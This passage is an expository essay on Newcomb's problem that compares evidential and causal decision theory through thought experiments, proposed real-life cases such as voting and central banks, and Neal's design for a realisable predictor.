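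An experiment needs an independent variable, which the experimenter changes to see its effects. In a drug trial, this is the treatment. Greene says that in decision theory it can be either the act or the theory that selects the act, and he thinks this explains the disagreement about Newcomb's problem.

He illustrates the point with a version by Joyce. A psychologist offers someone $1,000. Last Friday, he deposited $1,000,000 in her bank account if he expected her to refuse the offer, and nothing if he expected her to accept. If the experimenter varies the act and holds the deposit fixed, accepting always makes her $1,000 richer. But people whose decision theory tells them to refuse will usually have the million in their accounts if the experimenter instead varies the theory before the prediction.

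### When the agent can see the money

Greene's distinction matters even more in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Gibbard and Harper described. The agent sees what is in both boxes before she chooses. A follower of CDT takes both. So does a follower of EDT, because she can already see whether the million is there and learns nothing more about it from her choice. An accurate predictor foresees this, so followers of either theory usually find one box empty and get only $1,000. Followers of a theory that requires leaving the $1,000 behind, whatever they see, usually find the million. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, they average $900,000, compared with $101,000 for followers of EDT or CDT.

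EDT therefore loses by the same argument that its defenders use against CDT. Erica answers that someone looking at a full box has different evidence from someone looking at an empty one, so they face different choices and comparing them is unfair. EDT also leads people to avoid information. Wells calculates that a follower of EDT would pay up to $799,000, the difference between the two averages, to choose without looking.

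Someone who follows the one-boxing theory also does badly one time in ten, when they see an empty box and take only that box, leaving $1,000 behind. Greene notes that Arntzenius calls people who favour one-boxing in the transparent version insane.

Greene's account leads to three kinds of experiment:

| What the experimenter varies | What stays fixed | Ordinary version | Transparent version |
|---|---|---|---|
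| The act | Everything the act does not cause, including the prediction | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| The act | Only what the act gives no evidence about | One box | Two boxes |
| The theory | Everything the theory does not cause | One box | One box |

Greene prefers to vary the theory, because he finds it odd to think that being rational could hold someone back. On his view, if people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, those who tend to do best should be the most rational. A causal decision theorist could accept this but reply that the million is luck, which the experimenter should have made equal. Greene's method cannot settle that disagreement, because the experimenter has to decide what counts as luck before designing the experiment.

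The method distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the case of a smoker whose habit and cancer risk have a common cause. Neither the smoker's choice nor the decision theory she follows affects that cause. If she follows a theory that rules out smoking, she gives up some pleasure and does nothing to prevent cancer.

Greene also requires that rewards not essentially refer to the agent's theory, a condition close to the one for a fair problem. If a demon killed everyone who follows CDT, that would not show that CDT is a bad theory, just as poisoning everyone who takes a flu drug would not show that the drug doesn't work. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, so Greene rejects the claim that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. A two-boxer may think one-boxing is irrational, but irrationality does not trigger the reward.

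The experiment also has to begin when the agent can adopt a theory. If the prediction came before she was born, her theory could not have affected it. Greene says an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not how rationally she decides. This limits how much his method can help FDT, because if the predictor in the Bomb case died before the agent was born, the experiment gives her no reason to take the box with the bomb.

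Greene's experiments are thought experiments, so they need no participants, and their results follow from the description of the problem. He thinks this suits decision theory, which concerns possible worlds as well as the actual one. But a thought experiment cannot show that the predictor is less accurate than the experiment's author supposed, or that people fail to follow their own theory.

### Giving everyone the same opportunities

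Two-boxers object to scoring decision theories by wealth because the predictor puts more money in front of one-boxers. Wells looks for a problem in which everyone has the same chance of the same prizes and the theories still lead to different winnings.

A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must either take the box free or buy it for $3,000. Buying it is plainly foolish, since the contents are the same either way. Wells then adds a light and a predictor who has forecast whether the agent will buy the box. If the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects her to take the box free, the light is on. If it contains the bill and the predictor expects her to buy it, the light is off. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether the light is on. The agent can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to choose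 without looking.

Suppose the predictor is always right. For someone who has looked at the light, the options have these values under EDT:

| | Buy the box | Take it free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | About $2,667 |
| Light off | About −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

When the light is on, buying the box proves that the predictor expected her to buy it, so the box must contain the cheque and she gains $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If she takes it free, the cheque is only twice as likely as the bill, so the box is worth 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 ≈ $2,667. According to EDT, she should buy whether the light is on or off.

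Before she looks, however, she thinks the cheque and the bill are equally likely whatever she does. Buying the box is then worth −$2,000 and taking it free is worth $1,000. She foresees that looking at the light will lead her to buy, so she pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box free and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box free anyway and gains $1,000 on average. Wells imagines both women playing every month, each forgetting earlier rounds and believing that the current round is the only one. The follower of CDT gets steadily richer, even though each woman gets the cheque half the time.

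Wells concludes that EDT gives irrational advice. A defender might blame the loss on the woman's inability to commit in advance to taking the box for free, but Wells replies that the follower of CDT cannot commit in advance either and still does better.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed answers Wells by deriving four possible decision problems from Wells's example and arguing that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. He also offers another case in which followers of CDT have equal opportunities and end up poorer. As Weatherson explains the objection, the two women do not start in the same position, because each knows which theory she will use later. Weatherson points out that this objection, like the similar reply to Skalse's problem, would also defeat the original argument from riches.

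Weatherson does not conclude that CDT wins. He thinks that comparing riches can make almost any theory look better than another, and he gives an example in which the winner depends on a payoff that should be irrelevant. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and says "up" or "down". An opponent who has accurately predicted her strategy, but has not seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. The player's payoffs are:

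| Coin | Player says | Opponent guesses right | Opponent guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails | Down | 44 | 0 |

If the coin lands heads, everyone says "up". If it lands tails, a follower of EDT says "down" because the opponent will have foreseen this and will guess right, which gives her 44, while saying "up" would give her 34 on average. She averages 42 over both sides of the coin. A follower of the causal theory that Gallow defends says "up" every time, so the opponent learns nothing from it and has to guess at random, and she averages 127.

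Most of her advantage comes from the payoff of 400. If Weatherson changed it to 40, she would make the same choices but average only 37, less than the follower of EDT would. Yet this payoff is available only when the coin lands heads, and the theories disagree only about what to do when it lands tails.

### Paying to lose

A two-boxer who wins less than a one-boxer has still not lost any money. If she expects the opaque box to be empty, she has no reason to pay more than $1,000 to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer designed their offer of two boxes so that a follower of CDT would lose money she could have kept.

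The buyer may take at most one box. Each costs $1 and holds $3 unless the seller, who is right 75% of the time, expected her to take it. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that the seller expected her to buy nothing, a 30% chance that the seller expected her to buy the first box, and a 50% chance that the seller expected her to buy the second. Then she thinks there is a 70% chance that the first box contains money and a 50% chance that the second does. Under CDT, the boxes are worth:

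- First box: 0.7 × $3 − $1 = $1.10
- Second box: 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

She buys the first. But the seller has probably foreseen this, so she loses 25 cents on average.

Different beliefs would not help her. At most one box is empty, so she must always think that at least one box has a 50% or higher chance of containing money.

The seller does not need to be very accurate either. If she is right only 55% of the time, she can use $2.10 instead of $3. At least one box still seems to offer a gain of at least 5 cents (0.5 × $2.10 − $1), but buying one loses 5.5 cents on average (0.45 × $2.10 − $1).

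In another version, the seller lets the buyer pay 20 cents on Monday to cancel Tuesday's offer of the boxes. A buyer who follows CDT pays, because she expects that she would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average. This leaves her with a certain loss of 20 cents, when refusing both offers would have cost her nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer think a certain loss is more convincing than an average one, because EDT and CDT disagree about how to calculate averages.

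A causal decision theorist can less easily blame this loss on a lack of opportunity, because the buyer could have kept her money whatever the seller had predicted. But if the seller correctly predicts that a follower of EDT will buy nothing, both boxes contain $3, so the follower turns down a $2 profit. Chloe would count this against the follower, even though the follower has lost nothing.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz defends CDT by denying that it recommends buying a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer calculate expected utility from the buyer's beliefs before she deliberates, but Schwarz thinks she should choose an option only if it has the highest expected utility at the time of choice. No option meets this condition because, as with Paul's button, settling on any of them makes another look better. Schwarz concludes that she should remain undecided, as long as the seller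 cannot predict what she will end up doing. If she is then equally likely to end up with either box, she gains 50 cents on average, which is more than a follower of EDT gets. She also has no reason to pay on Monday.

If the seller can foresee what the buyer will do, the buyer has no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. Schwarz could understand someone saying that the options are then neither permitted nor forbidden. Oesterheld and Conitzer want more than this from a theory, because some agents are predictable. A seller who knows the source code of a program that uses no randomness can predict it perfectly. Even if the buyer decides by tossing a coin, the seller can leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will do so.

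They accept that a revised version of CDT might avoid the loss. For example, the buyer could consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. She would then buy neither box, but she would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### What a practical test would need

Suppose someone ran a real version of Newcomb's problem with 1,000 followers of EDT, 1,000 followers of CDT, and a predictor who was right 90% of the time. The EDT followers would win far more, but neither side would have to change its mind, because both expected this result. To settle their dispute with such a test, they would first have to agree on whether to score total winnings or how much each person's choice added to their winnings.

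Causal and evidential decision theorists would also have to agree on when the test begins. If an experimenter randomly assigned people a theory before the predictor examined them, one-boxers would get richer. If she waited until the predictor had filled the boxes and then randomly told people to take one or both, two-boxers would average $1,000 more, because the predictor could not have foreseen the assignment. Causal decision theorists could call this second test a proper controlled trial. Evidential decision theorists could object, as Erica does to one of Chloe's proposals, that it replaces predictable people with unpredictable ones.

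The choice of problems and payoffs matters too, since changing one number in Weatherson's game reverses the result. Each side would also have to say exactly which theory it was testing, and whether agents following that theory could toss coins or commit in advance. Weatherson lists four verdicts that causal theories give when the better option depends on the prediction. If a program bought one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's boxes and lost money, Schwarz could reply that it was not following the version of CDT he defends.

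Defenders of EDT and CDT can agree on a score when nobody has predicted the choice. In Wells's coin toss without the predictor and the light, taking the box free wins more money and also adds more. A practical test could show that someone who bought the box was choosing badly, but it could not distinguish EDT from CDT, because under both theories she should take it free.

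## Do decisions like Newcomb's problem occur in ordinary life?

A practical test can distinguish EDT from CDT only if people sometimes face decisions where the two theories recommend different acts. Philosophers have proposed several examples of such decisions. In most of them, a person can give something up to do what is a sign of a good outcome but doesn't cause it.

The same arithmetic applies to these cases. Let *c* be the cost of the act and *B* the value of the good outcome. Let *d* be the outcome's probability if the agent does the act minus its probability if she doesn't, given everything else she knows. Under CDT she should not pay *c*, because the act won't bring the outcome about. Under EDT she should pay it when

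*d* × *B* > *c*

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing costs $1,000 and the prize is $1,000,000, so *d* only has to exceed 0.001. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, *d* is 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1). Ordinary life has no such predictor, and *d* tends to shrink as the agent learns more about herself and other people.

### Smoking Lesion and the tickle defence

Suppose a woman is convinced that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. She thinks a gene variant makes people more likely to smoke and, separately, more likely to get cancer. She would slightly prefer to smoke, but she cares much more about avoiding cancer. Philosophers call this case Smoking Lesion, because in some versions the cause is a lesion instead of a gene. Almost everyone agrees that she should smoke. But smoking would be evidence that she has the variant, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining.

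The statistician R. A. Fisher took the gene hypothesis seriously in the 1950s, and Jeffrey puts numbers to it in *Decision*. The woman has a 30% chance of having the variant. Of people who have it, 90% smoke and 20% get cancer. Of people who don't, 50% smoke and 1% get cancer. It follows that 9.3% of smokers get cancer, compared with 2.5% of non-smokers and 6.7% of people overall. Let smoking be worth 5 to her and cancer −100:

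| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Under EDT | 5 − 9.3 = −4.3 | −2.5 |
| Under CDT | 5 − 6.7 = −1.7 | −6.7 |

Defenders of EDT usually reply with Eells's argument about self-knowledge, known here as the "tickle defence". Presumably the gene gives people an urge to smoke, and the woman can tell whether she feels that urge, or tickle. If she feels it, she should already think she probably has the variant, so she learns nothing more about her genes by lighting a cigarette. Her *d* falls to zero, and both theories recommend smoking.

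With these numbers, *d* doesn't have to fall that far. It starts at 0.068, and EDT recommends abstaining only while it is above 0.05. If what she knows about her urges reduces *d* by a third, the theories agree.

The defence assumes that the gene works through her desires and that she knows what they are. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a version in which the gene also affects whether someone who intends to smoke actually does. Ahmed replies that her real choice is then whether to try to smoke, and that trying is not evidence of the gene. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a discussion of Ahmed's book, Schwarz accepts this reply but doubts that a rational person must know her own desires. EDT requires her to choose the best act given her actual beliefs and desires, which she could do without being able to say what they are. Many psychologists think that people often act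 on desires they are unaware of.

Ahmed also suggests that deliberating would reveal the desire to her. Schwarz answers that this would come too late to affect her decision, because the thought that she will smoke is still bad news until she has made up her mind.

Schwarz then fills in the story so that the theories do disagree. In this version, the woman believes that the gene causes a craving so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone with the gene smokes, so not smoking would be excellent evidence that she doesn't have it. In fact she lacks the gene and only slightly wants to smoke, but she doesn't know this. EDT recommends abstaining and CDT recommends smoking. Schwarz is not entirely sure that the story is coherent. It is certainly unusual, since the woman has to be unable to tell a slight preference from an irresistible craving.

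Gallow points out in a review, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, that Eells meant the tickle defence to protect EDT. In an essay in the reviewed collection, José Luis Bermúdez uses the defence to argue that real Newcomb problems don't exist. His answer to doubts about self-knowledge, quoted in the blog post *Against Newcomb* (2025), is that Newcomb's problem is supposed to be a dilemma for the person in it, so she must be able to work out both recommendations herself, which requires knowing her own probabilities and utilities.

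That may be a fair account of what a dilemma is, but a practical test doesn't need one. If a woman who misreads her own desires follows one theory and her neighbour follows the other, an observer can still record what happens to them. Such a test would study ordinary people, whose self-knowledge is patchy.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, looked for the disputed structure in dealings between people. Two prisoners in separate rooms can each take $1,000 or leave it. If a prisoner leaves it, the other one gets $1,000,000. Each prisoner therefore faces these payoffs:

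| | The other leaves the $1,000 | The other takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction. Lewis argues that this difference is superficial. The prediction doesn't have to come before the agent's choice, as long as the agent can't affect it. There doesn't even have to be a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that could have been used to make one. The best such process would be watching a replica of the agent in the same situation. The most readily available replica, though a poor one, is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

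A poor replica is good enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. Let *r* be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Lewis shows that the theories part when the agent thinks that the two prisoners' choices will match with a probability, averaged over her two options, above

(1 + *r*) / 2

which gives the same 0.5005 as for Newcomb's predictor. Lewis adds that such dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life", in answer to people who refuse to draw lessons from fanciful cases.

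The dilemmas are common, but their payoffs are rarely a thousand to one. Suppose two shops are each considering a price cut. Either owner gains $4,000 by cutting, whatever the other does, and loses $10,000 if the other cuts. Then *r* is 0.4, and EDT recommends holding prices only if the owners' choices match at least 70% of the time. Rivals may well think that much alike, but both already know much of what makes them alike. An owner who knows that her competitor has cut prices every January can learn little more from her own inclination about what the competitor will do this January.

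Still, the tickle defence is weaker here than in the smoker's case. If two people reason in the same way, neither knows what she will conclude until she has finished reasoning, so she can't learn the answer from an earlier feeling. Ahmed rejects most of the proposed real cases but accepts some Prisoner's Dilemmas. But as Schwarz notes, neither answer to these is obviously wrong, so they don't show which theory is mistaken.

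Bermúdez denies that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same. In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, the players choose independently, and each has to think about what the other will do. If they are confident that they reason alike, each faces a player whose choice varies with her own, and Bermúdez says that this is no longer a game in the game theorist's sense. He may be right about the name, but Lewis's argument needs only a slight correlation between the choices, and all four outcomes remain possible. A shop owner can be in that position.

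If the shops stay open next year, her competitor will see the price cut and may retaliate. That retaliation would be an effect of her choice, so CDT too can recommend holding prices. To find a case where the two theories disagree, we would need owners who resemble each other, know little about each other and will not meet again.

### Elections, central banks and predestination

Gallow expects most readers to be surprised that anyone denies that real cases of Newcomb's problem exist, and gives voting as an example. A woman who goes to the polls gets evidence that people like her are going too, and so that her candidate will win, although her own vote is extremely unlikely to decide the election.

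Suppose a voter would pay $20 to avoid the effort of voting and $10,000 for her candidate to win. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends voting if her vote is evidence that raises the probability of victory by more than 0.2 percentage points. The strength of that evidence depends on what she already knows about turnout among people like her. If she knew nothing and considered every rate equally likely, she would estimate their turnout at two-thirds if she voted and one-third if she stayed home. If she knew what 1,000 such people had done, her own choice would move the estimate by only about 0.1 percentage points. In a close election, even that small change in expected turnout might raise the probability of victory enough for EDT to recommend voting.

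If she cares about other people, the theories may agree. Suppose she has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election and thinks the better candidate is worth $1 billion to the country. Her vote has an expected benefit of $100 through its effects alone, so CDT also recommends voting.

Bermúdez raises a different doubt about the payoffs. Loyalty, obligation and the symbolism of the act all affect how people feel about voting, so they might prefer to vote even if their votes made no difference. It is also unclear whether people treat their own votes as evidence of how others will vote. Ahmed cites a 1992 Canadian referendum in which students who planned to vote Yes expected a larger Yes vote than did students who planned to vote No. Bermúdez answers that some of them may have chosen Yes because they expected it to win. Bermúdez writes that voting is a case "where we need more detail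 about the backstory".

Most of the proposed cases may be open to the same objection. Answering it would require describing one real decision fully, including what the agent knows and wants, and showing that the theories still disagree. Economists have proposed monetary policy as a candidate. Businesses and workers set prices and wages according to what they expect the central bank to do. Once these are set, printing more money would raise employment for a while. But if businesses and workers are good at predicting the bank, a decision to print money is evidence that they expected it and have already raised prices, so it brings only inflation. EDT recommends restraint and CDT recommends printing.

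Bermúdez thinks that the tickle defence applies here too, since the central bank knows its own leanings before it acts. It can also learn much of what the public expects from surveys and wage agreements. The bank makes the same decision repeatedly, so printing money this year changes what people expect next year. This gives a bank that follows CDT a reason for restraint.

Gallow's other example avoids some of these difficulties. Some Calvinists believe that God settled long ago who will go to heaven, that nothing they do can change this, and that the chosen tend to live virtuously. For such a believer, resisting a temptation is evidence that she is chosen but has no effect on whether she is. EDT and CDT both evaluate her options using her own beliefs, so the example works even if her theology is false. Schwarz also thinks that Calvinists effectively face Newcomb's problem, and credits the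 point to the philosopher Michael Resnik.

A believer already has a lifetime of her own conduct as evidence of whether she is saved, and resisting one more temptation can't add much to it. She also knows how strongly she was tempted, which may itself be a sign. But *B* is so large that these points hardly matter. If heaven is worth a million times the pleasure she gives up, a *d* of just over one in a million is enough to outweigh that pleasure. To make the theories agree, the tickle defence would have to remove every trace of evidence from the act. They can still agree about her if she thinks sin is bad in itself, or wants to please God whatever God has decided. This is probably the best everyday example, but no experimenter could use it to see which theory does better, since nobody can check who went to heaven.

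### Reading faces

Nate Soares, one of the developers of FDT, claims that most decisions involving other people are like Newcomb's problem, because people constantly reveal how they make decisions through their expressions, posture and tone of voice, and others act on what they notice. These signals are unreliable, since a con artist can look honest, but Soares replies that the signals only have to be correlated with what people go on to do.

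The standard example of this kind is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is dying in the desert with no money on him. A driver who is very good at reading faces will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 once they arrive. When he is in town, paying can't save him, so under CDT he should keep his money. If he is going to reason that way, the driver sees it in his face and leaves him behind.

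However, this case doesn't separate CDT from EDT. As in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the man can already see how the other party acted, so EDT, like CDT, recommends keeping the money, while FDT recommends paying. If cases like this are common in everyday life, practical tests might help us evaluate FDT, but they would not settle the older dispute between CDT and EDT.

Soares also describes a job interview. Candidates who are going to be bold walk in looking confident, and those who are going to be timid walk in looking shy. A confident-looking candidate gets the job, worth $100,000, however she then behaves. A shy-looking one doesn't get it, and if she tries to be bold the interviewer laughs at her, which costs her $10. Under CDT a candidate should be timid, because she has already made her impression and boldness can only get her laughed at. Under EDT she should be bold,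 because boldness is a sign that she came in looking confident.

The theories disagree here only if she doesn't know how confident she looked. If she noticed her hands shaking, being bold is no longer evidence of a confident entrance, so EDT also recommends being timid. If she saw the interviewer warm to her, she gets the job whichever theory she follows. Real interviews also last long enough for a bold answer to improve a poor first impression, so being bold can help cause her to get the job.

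Reputation gives CDT an answer in many other cases. If the hitchhiker lives in the town and refusing to pay would cost him $2,000 in future favours, CDT recommends paying the $1,000. Many people would also feel ashamed to break the promise. If the hitchhiker would pay more than $1,000 to avoid that shame, all the theories recommend paying. Soares accepts that people usually cope with such situations by caring about honour and fairness, and that these feelings may have evolved in small groups whose members dealt with each other repeatedly. He points out that the feelings also help in one-off encounters. But they make his examples less useful as tests, because if people care about keeping their word, the payoffs are no longer the ones that made the theories disagree.

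### Are these decisions at all?

Briggs argued in the talk *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* that cases where causal and evidential rules disagree are rare, and that we can often deal with them by changing some other part of the description, without deciding which rule is right. Examples of such changes are Ahmed's suggestion that the smoker really chooses whether to *try* to smoke, and adding shame to the hitchhiker's payoffs. These changes are reasonable if they describe the agent more accurately, but evasive if made only to get the two rules to agree.

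Jeffrey at first accepted Newcomb problems as decision problems, with two-boxing as the solution, but he later argued in *Decision* that they are not decision problems at all. According to *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (Slezak 2005), Jeffrey's 2004 book also takes this view. Jeffrey compares Newcomb problems to the staircase in M. C. Escher's print that seems to climb forever, where each step looks fine but the whole is impossible.

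Jeffrey's argument concerns what stays fixed while someone deliberates. When a woman considers taking an umbrella, she may become more or less likely to take it, but her probability of getting wet if she takes it stays the same. By contrast, as the smoker becomes surer that she has the bad gene, her probability of cancer rises towards 20%, from 9.3% if she smokes and from 2.5% if she abstains. If she becomes surer that she lacks the gene, both probabilities fall towards 1%. Her probability of smoking given each gene stays fixed. Jeffrey concludes that she is finding out whether her genes have committed her to nine-to-one or even odds of smoking, not deciding whether to smoke.

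Jeffrey says the same about two prisoners who think alike. He holds that neither is really undecided, because each does not know what is already moving them both. But he grants that ordinary deliberation can also reveal what we are already committed to, and we don't usually conclude that there was nothing to decide. He even says that the smoker would be foolish to quit. If that is good advice, someone could also give her bad advice, and EDT and CDT can disagree about which advice is good.

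*Against Newcomb* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a rational agent can't know that her act will match the prediction before she knows what the act will be. If something guarantees a match, her deliberation makes no difference and she has no choice. If her deliberation does make a difference, she can't know that they will match. But in an example Jeffrey discusses, two bright children working on the same sum can expect to get the same answer before either has worked it out. An agent in a Newcomb problem also doesn't need to be certain of a match. If she thinks one is 60% likely, she has plenty of room to deliberate, and EDT and CDT still disagree.

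This dispute is partly about how to define a Newcomb problem. Bermúdez sets five conditions, one of which is that EDT and CDT recommend different acts. As Gallow explains, Bermúdez accepts that voters and Calvinists face these choices. He denies only that the choices meet that condition, because he thinks a real person can find out whatever is readily available about the "prediction" before she acts. Other contributors to the same collection define the problem differently, so they can disagree about whether it occurs even if they agree about which choices people face.

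Schwarz thinks even the original problem is not very unrealistic, because the agent only has to believe that someone has predicted her choice. He imagines giving someone a pill and telling her it stops her forming memories for a few minutes. A transparent box holds $10 for her favourite charity, and an opaque one holds $1,000 or nothing. She is told that she took the pill and faced the same choice yesterday, and that the $1,000 is there only if she took only the opaque box then. Paid actors could convince her that the method works. Schwarz expects many people would be more than 80% confident that the story was true.

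At 80%, the theories disagree even if people are not very consistent. Suppose that, if the story is true, there is a 60% chance that she made the same choice yesterday as she makes today. Her *d* is then 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.16. Under EDT, one-boxing gains the charity $160 and costs it $10. The pill may not exist, but Neal describes a predictor that someone could build without it.

Schwarz doesn't think it matters much whether such cases are common. If we can clearly understand a case in which EDT gives bad advice, that case counts against EDT even if no one ever faces it. The philosopher Huw Price denies that we can understand Newcomb's problem in this way, because he thinks anyone who treats her choice as evidence about the box must also think that it affects the box. If Price is wrong, Schwarz's point is a good answer to the objection that rare cases can't refute a universal theory. It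 doesn't help someone who hopes to find the fault in EDT by observing everyday decisions.

### How often, and by how much?

Experts disagree about how common these decisions are. Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, another review of the same collection, contrasts two views. Bermúdez thinks that an ideal agent could never face such a decision, while the political scientist Robert Grafstein seems to think that the world is full of them. Both could be right, because real agents, such as voters and shop owners, don't know their own minds as fully as an ideal agent does.

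Nobody has counted how often such decisions occur, but the examples suggest that they are probably a small share of all decisions. When someone chooses dinner or a route to work, *d* is usually zero apart from what the choice causes, and the theories agree. It is above zero when other people resemble the agent or have anticipated her. Even then, the theories agree most of the time, because she already knows much of what she would learn from her choice or because the choice has effects that favour the same act. Most of the remaining cases are choices about whether to contribute to something that many similar people could also contribute to, where each person's effect is tiny.

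The sums in dispute are usually modest too. By CDT's calculation, an agent who follows EDT in such a case loses *c*. By EDT's calculation, an agent who follows CDT loses *d* × *B* − *c*. For the voter whose choice shifts the probability of victory by one percentage point, these losses are $20 and $80. For a shop owner who thinks her rival's choice will match hers 75% of the time, *d* is 0.5, so they are $4,000 and $1,000. Her rival's choice could easily change her profits by more than either amount, so someone who saw only her accounts would have trouble telling whether she had followed the better theory or had a lucky year.

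## What happens when Newcomb's problem is made concrete?

If everyday life offers few clean Newcomb problems, someone could try to build one. Ahmed has written that no real person will ever face the original problem. Bermúdez challenged anyone who disagrees to describe a case in full, including why a rational participant would hold the probabilities that make EDT and CDT conflict. Neal takes up that challenge with a predictor that has no special powers but needs records of people's past choices, a source of random numbers and a lot of money.

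### A predictor that sorts people

Groups of people differ on average in almost everything, including how well they play backgammon, so they probably also differ in how often they take one box. A predictor can therefore sort participants into categories and predict that each will choose as people in their category usually do, without knowing why they choose that way.

In one of Neal's examples, 80% of the population belong to a group in which 5% of people take one box. The other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. Out of 1,000 participants, this gives:

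| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Large group (800 people) | 40 | 760 |
| Small group (200 people) | 110 | 90 |
| Total | 150 | 850 |

The obvious method is to predict two-boxing for the large group and one-boxing for the small one. This correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). Neal wants the same accuracy for both, so that a single figure applies whichever choice a participant is considering. The predictor can achieve this by also predicting one-boxing for a random 13.9% of the large group. It then gets about 6 more one-boxers right and about 105 more two-boxers wrong, so it correctly predicts about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. No other mix of predictions for these two groups gives a higher equal accuracy.

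EDT recommends one-boxing when the prediction accuracy is above 50.05%, and 77% is well above that. Under EDT, one-boxing has an expected value of $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000. CDT still recommends two-boxing.

The predictor has to find out how often each group one-boxes, but people's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do for real money. Neal's solution is to deceive a sample of people. The organisers tell them that the predictor already has a certain accuracy, perhaps bribe others to vouch for it, and watch what they choose. If the results don't allow predictions of that accuracy, the organisers try a different figure on a new sample, and repeat this until they can achieve the accuracy they announce. From then on they can tell participants the truth. There may be no figure above 50% that works, but Neal thinks this unlikely. The organisers would have to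 pay out about $312,000 per participant in the example above. Neal does not expect anyone to do it, but the argument requires only that we can imagine the problem without adding anything fantastic.

In *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, Slezak (2013) also proposes a feasible experiment, but uses it to support Jeffrey's comparison of Newcomb's problem to Escher's impossible staircase. As Neal describes the proposal, a machine would detect a decision in the brain about 0.4 seconds before the person became aware of it. Neal objects that Newcomb's problem has to leave people time to think after the prediction, since otherwise their deliberation could influence it.

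### What the participant must not know

An accuracy of 77% is useful to a participant only if it applies to her, so Neal requires that nothing she knows, including her private thoughts while deliberating, should change that figure.

Telling her too much can easily break this condition. Suppose a woman knows she is in the small group and that the predictor always predicts one-boxing for that group. She can be sure the million is there, so under EDT she should take both boxes. A woman who knows she is in the large group should think the chance of a million is 13.9% whatever she does, so she too should take both. The predictor is as accurate as before, but EDT and CDT now agree.

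Neal finds this mistake in a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show. An oracle who is right 99% of the time asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The story seems to mock her for it, but her classmates all favour two-boxing, so she could have worked out that the box was empty, and taking the $1,000 was sensible under either theory.

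Now suppose that the groups depend on something a participant can't observe, such as a gene variant or the size of her brain. Before she chooses, she thinks there is a 20% chance that she is in the small group. Of the 150 one-boxers, 110 are in that group, so if she takes one box the chance rises to 73%. If she takes both, it falls to 11%, because only 90 of the 850 two-boxers are. The probability that the box holds a million is then

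- One-boxing: 0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.77
- Two-boxing: 0.106 × 1 + 0.894 × 0.139 = 0.23

These match the predictor's announced accuracy, so Neal's condition holds.

The condition can also hold if she knows her group but has no idea how its members choose. Her own choice is then a small piece of evidence about people like her. Neal calculates that if the predictor is 70% accurate and she knows the two groups are equal in size, she should be 70% confident in the prediction. If she knows that the groups contain 80% and 20% of the population, her confidence should be about 72% in the larger group and 63% in the smaller. This strictly violates the condition, but EDT and CDT still disagree because even 63% is well above the threshold.

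Private knowledge is harder to deal with. A participant might think of an unusual argument for two-boxing and doubt that anyone with only her blood pressure and library records could have predicted it. The organisers could use narrow categories, in which apparently unusual people may be common, or keep the categories secret. Neal accepts that only a trial could show whether this would be enough.

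### One prediction for everyone

Neal suspects that the standard problem confuses people because the predictor makes a prediction about each participant, and therefore describes an impersonal version. The participants are adults in Toronto, and a trusted friend tells them that either 80% or 20% of the city's adults would take one box, without saying which. Everyone's opaque box holds a million if the figure is 80% and is empty if it is 20%.

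A woman who considers the two figures equally likely, and herself typical, can use her own choice as evidence. If she takes one box, her probability that most people do the same is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same calculation, taking both makes her 80% sure that most people take both. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. CDT recommends two-boxing, because she can't change what other people would do.

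In this case, either everyone in the city gets the million or nobody does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers therefore can't criticize two-boxers for ending up poorer. Two-boxers expect to be poor and one-boxers expect to be rich, but only because each person takes her own choice as a sign of what most people would do.

A one-boxer could reply by comparing cities. If all cities are equally large and half are of each kind, four-fifths of one-boxers live where the boxes are full, so one-boxers average $800,000 across all the cities and two-boxers average $201,000. Neal acknowledges the same pattern among groups of people playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, but answers that nobody controls which group they belong to. The impersonal problem therefore blocks the argument from riches only if we compare people within one city.

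### From smoking to boxes

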